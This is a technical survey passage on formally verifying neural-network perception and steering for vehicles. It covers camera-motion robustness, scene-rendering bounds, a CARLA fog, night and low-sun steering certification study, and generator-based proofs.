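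The runway classifier is closer to a real application. It helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach by reporting whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues proved that its answer stays the same for 16% of test images under movements of 10 cm, and for 1% under rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 10 cm in less than two milliseconds. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, so these figures reflect an ordinary classifier rather than the best possible one.

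### Whole scenes

If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, an object 5 m away shifts by 16 pixels in the image and one 50 m away by 1.6, so near objects cover and uncover distant ones. Four methods account for these changes by including a model of the camera and the scene in the proof, much as CAMUS proposed for simulators. Two represent the scene as coloured triangles, one as a pair of lines, and one as soft, translucent blobs called Gaussians.

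| Method | What it over-approximates | Largest scene | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-invariant regions | Nothing in the images | About 800 triangle edges | About an hour |
| Interval images | The colours each pixel can take | 95,850 triangle edges | 76 hours |
| NNLander-VeriF | The aircraft's motion | Two lines | 76 seconds per region of states |
| Abstract rendering | The colours each pixel can take | 878,217 Gaussians | 20 minutes, for the images alone |

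An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions from which the camera records exactly the same image. Such regions exist because pixels are coarse, which VeriVis also used to handle rotation angles. The verifier divides the starting positions into these regions and runs the network once for each, so the network can be of any size. The difficulty is that there can be many regions. Mitra and colleagues note that their number is limited only by the number of possible images. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the tool AirVerif took more than nine hours to find 22 regions.

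In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D’Souza and colleagues replace exact images with interval images to handle larger scenes. An interval image stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel. To compute it, the program tracks a range of depths for each triangle. For example, a scene might have a red triangle about 10 m away and a green one at least 20 m away, against a white background. If the red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position, the pixel must be red. If it covers the pixel from only some positions, the pixel may be red, green or white. The smallest ranges that contain those three colours run from 0 to 255 in every channel, so the interval image also allows blue and black, which appear nowhere in the scene.

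The tool then uses α,β-CROWN to find which directions the network might output for that interval image, moves the set of positions accordingly, and repeats. If the set touches an obstacle, the tool traces the collision back and splits the positions more finely to check whether it is real. Habeeb and colleagues applied this method to a drone that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line, using 49 × 49 pixel images. Analysing the scene of buildings took 48 minutes.

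The largest proofs show less about the network than their size suggests. In a city scene with 68,400 edges, the tool took 82 hours to prove that the drone could fly 10.5 m safely. The interval images ruled out none of the three possible directions in any of the 403 sets of positions the tool examined, so the proof covered every sequence of directions and would have succeeded with any network. In the scene of buildings, the interval images ruled out 23 of 36 directions, so that proof did depend on the network. When the distance was 25.5 m, the tool had still not decided five scenes after 20 hours.

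In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model the camera as a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights and place it in front of the network that lands an aircraft. Modelling a camera requires dividing by distance, which ReLUs can't do exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state using the positions of the ends of the runway's edges in the image instead of coordinates in metres. A pixel is white if a runway edge crosses one of its four sides. Checking this means comparing the signs of pairs of numbers, and two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|. ReLUs can compute these absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

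The camera network reproduces the model's black-and-white images exactly, but it needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. For the paper's 16 × 16 images and two lines, it needs 34,816 ReLUs, compared with 256 in the landing network. The lane-keeping camera would need about 21 million per line. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the aircraft's states into 4,096 regions. Checking them all at 76 seconds each would take about three and a half days.

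*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals with scenes made of Gaussian splats, which a program can learn from photographs of a real place. Ordinary rendering projects each Gaussian onto the image, computes its opacity at each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Abstract rendering replaces each operation with linear bounds that hold for a whole range of camera positions and angles. If the depth order is uncertain, bounds based on sorting can count the same Gaussian several times. The method therefore compares the Gaussians in pairs and dims one only where the other may be in front of it. In an example with three Gaussians, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value in sampled images was 0.574.

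The bounds are much looser in large scenes. On a scale where the distance between black and white is 1.73, the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour limits in an airport scene was 0.64, compared with 0.07 in sampled images. Sampling misses some extremes, but probably not enough to explain a ninefold difference. In one city scene, abstract rendering took 111 seconds and gave an average gap of 0.32, while interval images took 29 minutes and gave a gap of 0.14. Abstract rendering also handles camera rotation, which interval images don't. However, the experiments bound only the images, and it remains open whether a verifier could prove anything useful about a vision network from such loose bounds.

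### Hundredths of a millimetre, or a probabilistic certificate

The competition has its own test of camera movement, MetaRoom, which uses detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor objects. Networks with four or six layers sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes, and the verifier must prove that the class does not change when the camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues give typical movements of 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. That rotation would shift the lane-keeping image, with its focal length of 800 pixels, by less than 1/250 of a pixel. A car standing still with its engine running vibrates by far more than this, so an engineer can learn almost nothing about a car from such a proof.

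Camera-motion smoothing covers movements ten thousand times larger, but its guarantee is weaker. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) builds a new classifier around any existing image classifier. The new classifier picks many random camera positions near the current one, obtains an image for each from the scan, and returns the original classifier's most common answer. After a small movement, most of the random positions could equally have been picked before it, so a clear majority answer can't change.

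If the random movements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard smoothing result guarantees the same answer for any movement shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the winning answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 10 cm and p = 0.84, the answer stays the same for movements of up to about 10 cm. On the MetaRoom data, Hu, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.7% for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object.

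The certificate is probabilistic because the classifier can only estimate p from a finite number of images, so it can be false. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) argues that this makes such methods inadequate for safety-critical uses, and proposes a deterministic method instead. The objection isn't decisive, because more samples can make a false certificate as unlikely as an engineer wants. A bigger problem is that the guarantee applies to the new classifier, so a car would have to use that classifier, which needs a three-dimensional model of the surroundings and many images for every decision. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) reduces the computation by adding the randomness to pixels instead of camera positions. It reaches about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected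 images.

### What the proofs assume

All of these methods require the geometry of the scene, and they model the camera as a pinhole, with perfect focus and no lens distortion. Durand and colleagues assume that software has already removed the distortion. Many real cameras record an image row by row, which a pinhole model does not include. If recording takes 20 milliseconds while the car turns at 20 degrees a second, the bottom row is about 6 pixels out of line with the top one.

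The light stays fixed too, but when a real car turns towards a low sun, the glare increases as the view shifts. The homography method also assumes that nothing blocks the view of the flat surface. This is reasonable for a sign above an empty road, but the car ahead often hides lane markings. The triangle and Gaussian methods account for objects that hide one another, though Habeeb and colleagues leave moving objects to future work.

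For splats and scans, the reconstruction must also match the real place. Abstract rendering guarantees that its limits contain every image of the splat scene, but those limits don't account for errors in the fitted Gaussians, which may occur where the photographs were blurred or missed a corner. Habeeb and colleagues defend synthetic scenes by citing studies in which most of the safe and unsafe behaviour seen in simulation recurred on a real track. Those studies support using such scenes to look for failures, but a proof requires simulation and reality to match every time.

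Each whole-scene proof also covers only one place. To cover every road in a lane keeper's ODD, an engineer would have to model and verify each stretch separately, and do both again after roadworks.

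## A worked example: steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues cover every step from requirement to verdict, and they test the same networks by both formal verification and simulated driving. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one steering network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They drove all four networks in every condition and separately computed how far each condition could shift the steering.

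### From lane width to a steering limit

These networks turn an image directly into a steering command, so the requirement has to limit the steering error. The car has 0.668 m to spare on each side. Let δ be a constant steering error in radians, v the speed and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. For small angles, the error accelerates the car sideways at v²δ/L, so after T seconds the car has moved sideways by

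½ · (v²δ/L) · T².

Setting this equal to 0.668 m gives

δ = 2L · 0.668 / (v²T²).

At 20 mph, v is 8.94 m/s. Ghalan and colleagues use T = 1.85 s, and a wheelbase of 3.0 m reproduces their result:

δ = (2 × 3.0 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 4.008 / 273.5 = 0.0147 rad, or 0.84°.

Full steering is 70°, so the limit is 0.84/70 = 0.0120 of full steering.

In this formula, nothing corrects the steering error, so even a tiny constant error eventually takes the car out of its lane. An error of half the limit takes 2.6 s to do so. In practice, a working network steers back when the car drifts, and T is how long an error lasts before that happens. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering error at which the car began to leave its lane on highway laps, and kept the same value for the arterial road. The highway verdicts stay the same over a range of T that spans a factor of 1.7 and includes 1.5 s,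 roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise. However, the formula squares T, so using 1.5 s would raise the limit by about 50%.

The choice of vehicle model matters too. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) calculated that a steering error of 2.5° would move a car 1 m sideways in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. That figure fits a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to the lane. But a car with a constant steering error keeps turning, and for a 3.0 m wheelbase the formula above gives only 0.68°.

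### Blending clear and degraded images

For each camera position and direction (a pose), Ghalan and colleagues rendered one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The perturbation set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = (1 − s) · x_clear + s · x_degraded, for s from 0 to 1.

They first tried an analytic fog model, but its R² was only 0.848, leaving about 15% of the variation unexplained. A proof based on that model would have covered images somewhat different from those the car encounters in CARLA's fog. The blend matches CARLA's image exactly at s = 1.

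They also gave up on a real paired dataset and on rain, both of which are awkward for this method. A blend needs two images from exactly the same pose, but a real car that returns on a foggy day won't stop in precisely the same place with the same traffic around it. Blending a rainy image with a clear one makes the drops fainter, whereas lighter rain has fewer drops.

Blended fog has a similar problem. In the standard formula, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) also uses, the share of light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. The table covers the earlier fog, with 100 m of visibility, blended with the clear image at s = 0.41. It shows the share of an object's light that arrives in the blend and the visibility at which real fog would let the same share through.

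| Distance to object | Share of light in the blend | Visibility in matching real fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.89 | 270 m |
| 50 m | 0.68 | 390 m |
| 200 m | 0.59 | 1,140 m |

No single fog matches all three rows. The blend keeps at least 59% of an object's light at any distance, while real fog would eventually hide the object. Blending also gets low sun wrong, because real shadows lengthen as the sun sinks, while a blend of high and low sun shows a faint short shadow and a faint long one together.

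CARLA can render intermediate weather directly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied its fog density from 0 to 100% and the sun's altitude from −90° to 90°. An engineer could therefore render each pose at 17 fog densities and blend only images with neighbouring densities. The blends would stay close to CARLA's own fog, and the verifier would have only 16 short ranges to bound, the same number that Ghalan and colleagues used.

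### Computing the certificate

The study computes its bounds at one pose for every eighth steering command, or about every 14 m at 20 mph. The arterial road has 133 poses over about 1.9 km. At each pose, the program divides the range of s into 16 intervals and uses bound propagation to calculate a limit on how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. It takes the worst of the 16 results in each direction and averages these over all the poses. If the average deviation is no more than 0.0120 of full steering, the network counts as "certified" for that condition.

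Ghalan and colleagues average the steering error because an error that soon changes sign hardly moves the car. They first used the error on the worst single image, but that measure rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order. The number of intervals also affects the result. With only four, one case came out at 1.07 times the limit.

The certificate lets the strength differ at every pose. A tester can still find the worst average without trying every combination of strengths, because each pose contributes to the average separately. With ten strengths per pose, the tester runs the network on 1,330 images of the arterial road and averages the worst result from each pose. This gives the worst average among all 10¹³³ combinations. Ghalan and colleagues point out that these are too many to drive, but they say the same of sampling, which this method makes easy. The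 proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten samples.

The freedom to vary the strength also makes the certificate harder to obtain. Suppose there are two poses and two intervals, with these upper bounds on the error, as multiples of the limit:

| | Weak fog | Strong fog |
|---|---|---|
| Pose A | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Pose B | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With strong fog at A and weak fog at B, the average is 1.3, so the network fails. If the whole road has the same fog, the average is 0.7 in weak fog and 0.75 in strong fog, so the network passes. Both results use the same four bounds, combined differently. Ghalan and colleagues could therefore have checked whether they could prove that the network passes in uniform fog with almost no extra computation.

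### Comparing the certificates with the drives

The table gives all 16 results. The distance is the car's largest offset from the lane centre, against a limit of 0.668 m.

| Road | Trained on | Tested in | Drive | Largest offset | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Clear | Passed | 0.28 m | Yes (trivially) |
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Passed | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | No |
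| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | No |
| Highway | All four | Clear | Passed | 0.12 m | Yes (trivially) |
| Highway | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | Passed | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Clear | Passed | 0.42 m | Yes (trivially) |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | – | No |
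| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | No |
| Arterial | All four | Clear | Passed | 0.40 m | Yes (trivially) |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | Passed | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.67 m | Yes |

The four clear results are trivial because the method measures every change from the clear image. Of the other 12, the certification result matches the driving result in 10. In the remaining two, the network drives cleanly but the method doesn't certify it. No certified network left its lane, although the one in low sun on the arterial road used nearly the whole margin.

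The certificate matched 10 of the 12 results, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghalan and colleagues verified a network only after it had stayed in its lane in every condition it was trained on, so they already knew that the networks trained on all four conditions would pass. Only the six results for the clear-trained networks were not known in advance. The certificate matched all six, but five were failures that could have been predicted by assuming that a network fails in any condition missing from its training. The certificate did better than that assumption only for fog on the highway. The highway results also aren't fully independent, since T came from drives on that road.

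Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths that push the average steering error on the arterial road to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so the two disagreements don't come from loose bounds. No single strength applied to the whole road exceeded the limit, which is consistent with the clean drives. A changing strength is partly realistic for fog, which comes in patches, but night conditions don't change every 14 m, so the night result is of little practical concern. Both results also depend on the fitted value of T. With T at 1.5 s, the same sequences would give only 0.78 and 0.80 times the limit.

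### Did the proof find failures between the test cases?

Ghalan and colleagues suggest that the method can reveal failures at intermediate strengths that an ordinary test at full strength would miss. Their evidence is that the clear-trained network left its lane on every lap of the arterial road in fog and in low sun. The errors below are averaged over the road and given as multiples of the limit.

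| Condition | Error at full strength | Worst error at any single strength | Strength at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

The car drove only in full-strength conditions, and it left its lane even though the computed error for those conditions was within the limit. Its camera never recorded the blends at 0.41 or 0.60, so the intermediate strengths do not explain the departure, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

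Similarly, on the highway, the clear-trained network left its lane in low sun even though the computed error stayed within the limit at each individual strength, including full strength. So in three of the five failed drives, the average error in the condition driven looked acceptable. The certificate was still correct in all three because it also covers other strengths, but an average error within the limit evidently doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

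Averaging over the whole road is a likely reason. The limit is for an error that lasts 1.85 s, while a lap of the arterial road takes about three and a half minutes. Roughly three quarters of that road is straight. If the network made all its errors in the bends, and always in the same direction, the averages of 0.69 and 0.37 would mean errors of about 2.8 and 1.5 times the limit there, enough to leave the lane. Errors to the left in some bends and to the right in others could average to zero. An average over a few seconds would be a better test, but it would need poses closer together than 14 m.

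The network's ordinary steering errors also use up some of the margin. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network strayed 0.42 m from the centre in clear conditions, which left 0.25 m. The certificate doesn't account for this error and leaves the full 0.668 m for the disturbance. By the formula for T, an error of 0.69 times the limit moves the car 0.46 m. If both errors push the car the same way at the same place, the total is 0.88 m. For low sun, the corresponding total is 0.67 m, about equal to the full margin. A stricter certificate would first subtract the error in clear conditions from the margin.

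T may also differ between conditions. A network that can barely detect the lane in fog may take longer to steer back. If errors lasted 2.3 s in fog and 3.1 s in low sun, the full-strength errors in the table would be enough to take the car out of its lane.

Finally, the car may have drifted away from the recorded poses. The recorded images cover the whole lap, but these networks left the lane before finishing it, so the recording can't include every image the networks received as the car drifted. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a general difference between tests on recorded data, which use situations produced by an expert's driving, and closed-loop tests, where the system's own driving produces the situations.

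Ul Haq and colleagues tested three public steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios, both on prepared images and with the network driving the car. In 40, 57 and 53 of the scenarios respectively, the network's average error on the images was below 2.5°, but the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre when the network drove. In one scenario, every error on the images was below 1° and the car still ended up more than 1.5 m off centre. The 2.5° limit is lenient, which explains some of these cases, but they report that halving it didn't change their conclusion.

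Similar gaps appear in larger driving systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared seven systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) and found no significant correlation between errors in the systems' planned paths on recorded data and their scores when driving. They suggest that small deviations lead to larger ones, though their data can't show that this is the cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in *BridgeSim* (2026) that the correlation between scores on recorded data and scores in simulated driving weakened as the drives became longer.

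Theory also gives a reason to expect drift. Ghalan and colleagues trained their small networks to imitate a teacher network, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in systems that seem well behaved. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that drift caused these failures.

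Ghalan and colleagues have published their networks and the captured images, so some of these explanations can be checked without driving again. If the full-strength errors are large just before the places where the car left its lane, averaging hid the failure, but if they are small there, drift or slow correction is more likely.

Finding out whether real failures occur at intermediate strengths requires new drives. A simulator could render the clear and the foggy image from the car's current position, blend them at s = 0.41 and feed the result to the network as it drives. Since the blend isn't real fog, a second set of drives should use CARLA's own intermediate fog settings. Such sweeps are practical, since *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety* (2024) describes 95 simulated runs in which a car had to stop behind an ambulance in heavy rain, with fog settings from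 5% to 100%.

Ghalan and colleagues call these findings preliminary and plan closed-loop tests at intermediate strengths. The low-sun result is more likely to be a real failure, because its error of 1.87 stays above the limit even if T is 1.5 s. The fog result of 1.01 would drop below the limit if T were 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s.

### Small networks and narrow margins

The networks are far smaller than a production system's, but their small size didn't make fog easier to certify, because the fog bounds widened as the networks shrank. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two roads to their shape. The tightest bends on the arterial road have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway.

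The clean drives on the arterial road may also be hard to repeat. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on all four conditions, in two sizes with eight random initialisations each, and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter pass mark. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher network strayed 0.47 to 0.51 m from the lane centre in fog, which is 70 to 77% of the available margin.

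## Using a learned image generator inside a proof

Ghalan and colleagues could verify steering in fog because CARLA renders a clear and a foggy image from the same pose. There are no such pairs, and no formula, for skid marks, worn paint and everything else that differs from one stretch of road to the next. An engineer can instead train a neural network to generate images of these variations. This generator has the same kinds of layers as the vision network, so a verifier can analyse the two as a single network.

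### Joining the two networks

The generator G takes the vehicle's state s and a few latent variables z, and outputs an image. Each training image comes with its true state, so the latent variables come to account for whatever else varies between images. The engineer then feeds the output of G straight into the vision network p. The joined network has only a handful of inputs, and the property to prove is

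Φ(s, p(G(s, z))) for every s in S and every z in Z,

where S is the range of states, Z is the range of latent values (usually a box) and Φ is the requirement. This is the CAMUS property with a learned generator in place of the simulator.

The true state s is an input to the generator G, so Φ can be an error bound such as |p(G(s, z)) − s| ≤ 0.3 m. Any counterexample includes the state (for instance, 1.2 m right of centre and pointing 3° left), so a program can sort the failures without anyone looking at the images.

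Most of this work uses one of two kinds of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each image into a few latent values and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The decoder can then serve as the generator.

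### A taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used this construction to verify a whole control loop. The vehicle is a Cessna 208B aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the offset p from the centre line and the heading error θ. The vision network estimates both, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and the angles in degrees.

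They recorded 10,000 images along 200 m of runway, with offsets of up to 11 m and heading errors of up to 30°, and reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator's two latent variables are meant to capture what changes along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

Their first generator was a convolutional GAN, which most verifiers couldn't handle. They trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce its images. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it then produced only images of the gaps between dashes. This fault, called mode collapse, occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real.

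For the proof, Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°. The following example shows the calculation for the cell with p from 2.06 to 2.23 m and θ from 0 to 0.47°. It assumes one-second steps and uses an invented steering range.

1. The verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. Suppose that the result is −2.5° to −1.0°.
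2. The aircraft moves sideways by 5·sin θ metres, which is at most 0.04 m. Its front and back wheels are 5 m apart, so at this speed its heading changes by about the steering angle. The new offset lies between 2.06 and 2.27 m, and the new heading error between 0 − 2.5 = −2.5° and 0.47 − 1.0 = −0.53°.
3. This region overlaps 2 × 5 = 10 cells, and the method counts all of them as reachable.

To find the safe cells, the program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge (10 m from the centre) as a failure. It then marks every cell from which a marked cell is reachable, and repeats this until no new cells are marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway.

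The guarantee covers every starting offset on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also tracked all the states the aircraft could reach when it starts within 10 m and 10° of the centre line. After 16 seconds, the set of possible states had shrunk to a small region around the centre, which the aircraft then never leaves.

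The verifier allows any latent values at every step, whatever they were at the step before, so the proof covers even a runway whose dashes appear and vanish from one second to the next. This makes the result stronger than necessary, as it did when Ghalan and colleagues let the fog change at every pose.

A road scene would be much harder. The runway is straight and empty, and the light never changes. A road adds bends, shadows, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, each of which needs its own state or latent variables. Adding just three state variables (the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed) would raise the number of cells from 16,384 to 34 billion at the same resolution.

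### Which images the proof covers

The proof covers every image that the generator can make from the chosen states and latent box, and no others. There are infinitely many of these images, but the taxiing generator has only four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Practically every real image lies at least slightly off that surface.

The latent box may also cover less of the latent space than it appears to. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on latent values from −1 to 1 but verified only −0.8 to 0.8, because images near the edges contained artefacts. The proof therefore leaves out 36% of the latent square used in training. With many latent variables, the share left out can be far larger. If each variable follows a normal distribution, a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.5% of random draws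 for 2 variables, but only 25% for 512.

To measure how well the generator covers real images, Katz and colleagues compute the distance from each training image oᵢ, with state sᵢ, to the nearest image that the generator can make for that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖.

The distance is Euclidean: the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A verifier finds the minimum. Recall is the share of images with dᵢ no larger than a chosen limit r. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black, though the error is usually spread over the whole image.

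Recall depends on r, so Katz and colleagues plot it as a curve. The generator they used had smaller, more tightly grouped distances than the one with mode collapse. Its worst image showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, whereas the other generator's worst image was missing large parts of a dash. The metric therefore detected the mode collapse. But all the images came from the same 200 m of runway the generator was trained on, so the curve provides no evidence about the rest of the runway.

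The average distance can also be good when the generator misses an entire kind of scene. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 images show a dry runway and lie 0.3 from the nearest generated image, while 100 show a wet runway that reflects the sun and lie 2.5 away. The average distance is 0.32, and recall at r = 1 is 99%, but the generator can't produce a wet runway and the proof covers none of the 100 images. Computing recall separately for wet runways would give zero and reveal the gap, but only if someone had collected and labelled images of them.

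Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters for driving. Suppose that a pedestrian in a grey image of 640 × 480 pixels is 23 pixels tall and 8 wide and differs from the background by 0.3 in brightness. A generator that leaves her out but is otherwise perfect has a distance of 0.3 × √184 ≈ 4.1. One that includes her but makes every pixel 0.01 too bright has a larger distance of 0.01 × √307,200 ≈ 5.5.

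One remedy is to verify a ball of pixel noise around every generated image, so that the proof also covers nearby real images. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator's variation with pixel noise in future work. In the pedestrian example, however, a ball large enough to cover the harmless brightness error would also contain images with the pedestrian erased.

### Reducing error over several steps

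The calculation for the taxiing aircraft overestimates where the aircraft can go, for two reasons. It pairs the lowest heading in a cell with the strongest steering to the left, though the two may never occur together. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces the first error by analysing the vehicle's motion together with the two networks. It reduces the second by unrolling, or chaining several control steps into one large network and rounding only at the end.

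On the taxiing aircraft, Cai and colleagues' version of the original method ended with 661 reachable cells around the centre line. Including the motion lowered this to 383, and chaining two steps lowered it to 240. The first attempt to include the motion failed because the initial bounds that the verifier α,β-CROWN computed on the steering angle were so loose that they passed 90°, where the tangent becomes infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, which computes a ReLU network's outputs exactly.

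They then applied the method to a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into 100 × 100 cells. The generated images have 24 times as many values as the runway images. With a convolutional controller that issues 20 commands a second, they could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe by analysing one step at a time, even when the vehicle was far away and the car was barely moving.

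Rounding to whole cells causes this failure. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 cm between commands, but a cell is 60 cm long. Once any part of the car's possible range crosses into the next cell, the method treats that whole cell as reachable and computes the next step from all of it. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed range reaches an obstacle 60 m away, though the car would have moved only 1.5 m.

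Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes starting from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. A controller with transformer layers did better, with 5,707 cells proved safe and under 8% undecided. Longer chains soon become impractical because each step adds another copy of both networks and another set of latent variables.

Issuing commands less often also helped, because the car then moves further between commands relative to the size of a cell. At 5 commands a second instead of 20, the undecided share for the convolutional controller fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 4.4%. An engineer who chose the design with the most proved cells would therefore choose a slightly worse brake.

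The braking proofs cover very little visual variety. The generator has four latent variables for everything except distance, but Cai and colleagues let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the latent values ran from −1 to 1 in training, as they did for the runway, these ranges cover one hundred-millionth of the latent space. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges and more latent variables will require faster verifiers.

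### Other ways to choose the images

A generator can also keep a verifier away from meaningless images. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues place a VAE decoder in front of a network, so that a property must hold for every latent value in a box instead of every input. They tested 20 properties of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, for example that any image classified as a sneaker scores higher as a sandal than as a shirt. Without the decoder, search tools found counterexamples that looked like random noise, much like the textureless images that the Audi engineers had to discard. With the decoder, many counterexamples resembled shoes or trousers.

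The decoder also made some proofs possible. With it, the verifier nnenum produced 25 proofs over five runs of the 20 properties. Toledo and colleagues had expected few or no proofs without a decoder, and they obtained none. To measure realism, they rebuilt each counterexample with a larger VAE and compared the result with the original. Adding the decoder raised the median similarity from below 0.1 to above 0.6. Images that a VAE can draw score higher on this measure, so the increase is evidence of greater realism but probably overstates the improvement.

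Another option is to start from a real image and use the generator only to alter it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a method of this kind that he developed with Haoze Wu and others and applied to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The generator G takes an image x and latent values z that describe a learned change, so the proof must cover every image G(x, z) for a fixed x and a small range of z. Such generators often use S-shaped activation functions, which are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLUs, so the method tightens these bounds step by step.

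The engineer could train the generator on clear and rainy road images, then use it to add rain to any clear photograph. The competition's version is much simpler. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 72 problems in this group test whether a digit classifier still classifies a digit correctly after a generator slants it. A formula can also slant a digit, so these problems test a verifier's ability to handle generators more than they extend the range of conditions it can cover.

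Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, define three kinds of latent set:

- a line between the latent values of two images, such as the same object seen from two angles
- a range of one latent variable with a trained meaning, such as the distance to the object
- a box around the latent values of one image, which should contain its common variations.

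The line could also describe rain, which Ghalan and colleagues gave up on modelling by blending pixels. If the generator has learned what light rain looks like, a line between the latent values of a clear image and a rainy one could pass through images with fewer drops than the rainy one.

Hanspal and Lomuscio object to placing a generator in front of the network. If the generator can't draw glasses, for example, the verifier may wrongly report that glasses don't affect a face classifier. Running every query through the generator also takes a lot of computation. They instead split the vision network into early layers that extract features and later layers that make the decision. An extra invertible layer translates the features into latent values. The verifier starts from a set of latent values, translates it back into features and analyses only the later layers. Verification uses the decoder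 only to draw counterexamples.

This makes the amount of computation needed for the proof almost independent of image size. But the network under test now helps define the set of images, as it did with the Audi bend classifier. The set can therefore leave out images that the early layers represent incorrectly, such as an image of a pedestrian in fog.

### Controllers on a simulated road

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied the decoder-first construction to steering. They recorded 80 × 64 pixel greyscale images from a car driving itself around a single-lane track in CARLA, and trained a VAE with eight latent variables. They grouped the images by steering command, such as left or right, and drew a many-sided region around each group in the latent space. For each region, the verifier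 had to prove that the steering stays within the matching range for every image the decoder can make from that region.

They checked five such properties for each of two networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. Both passed all five on clean images. Each check took under a second, whereas verifying two of the properties directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds. To test changes in brightness and motion blur, they trained new VAEs on images that included these effects. NvidiaNet failed one property when brightness varied by 20% either way. ResNet18 passed all five up to 40% but failed two at 50%.

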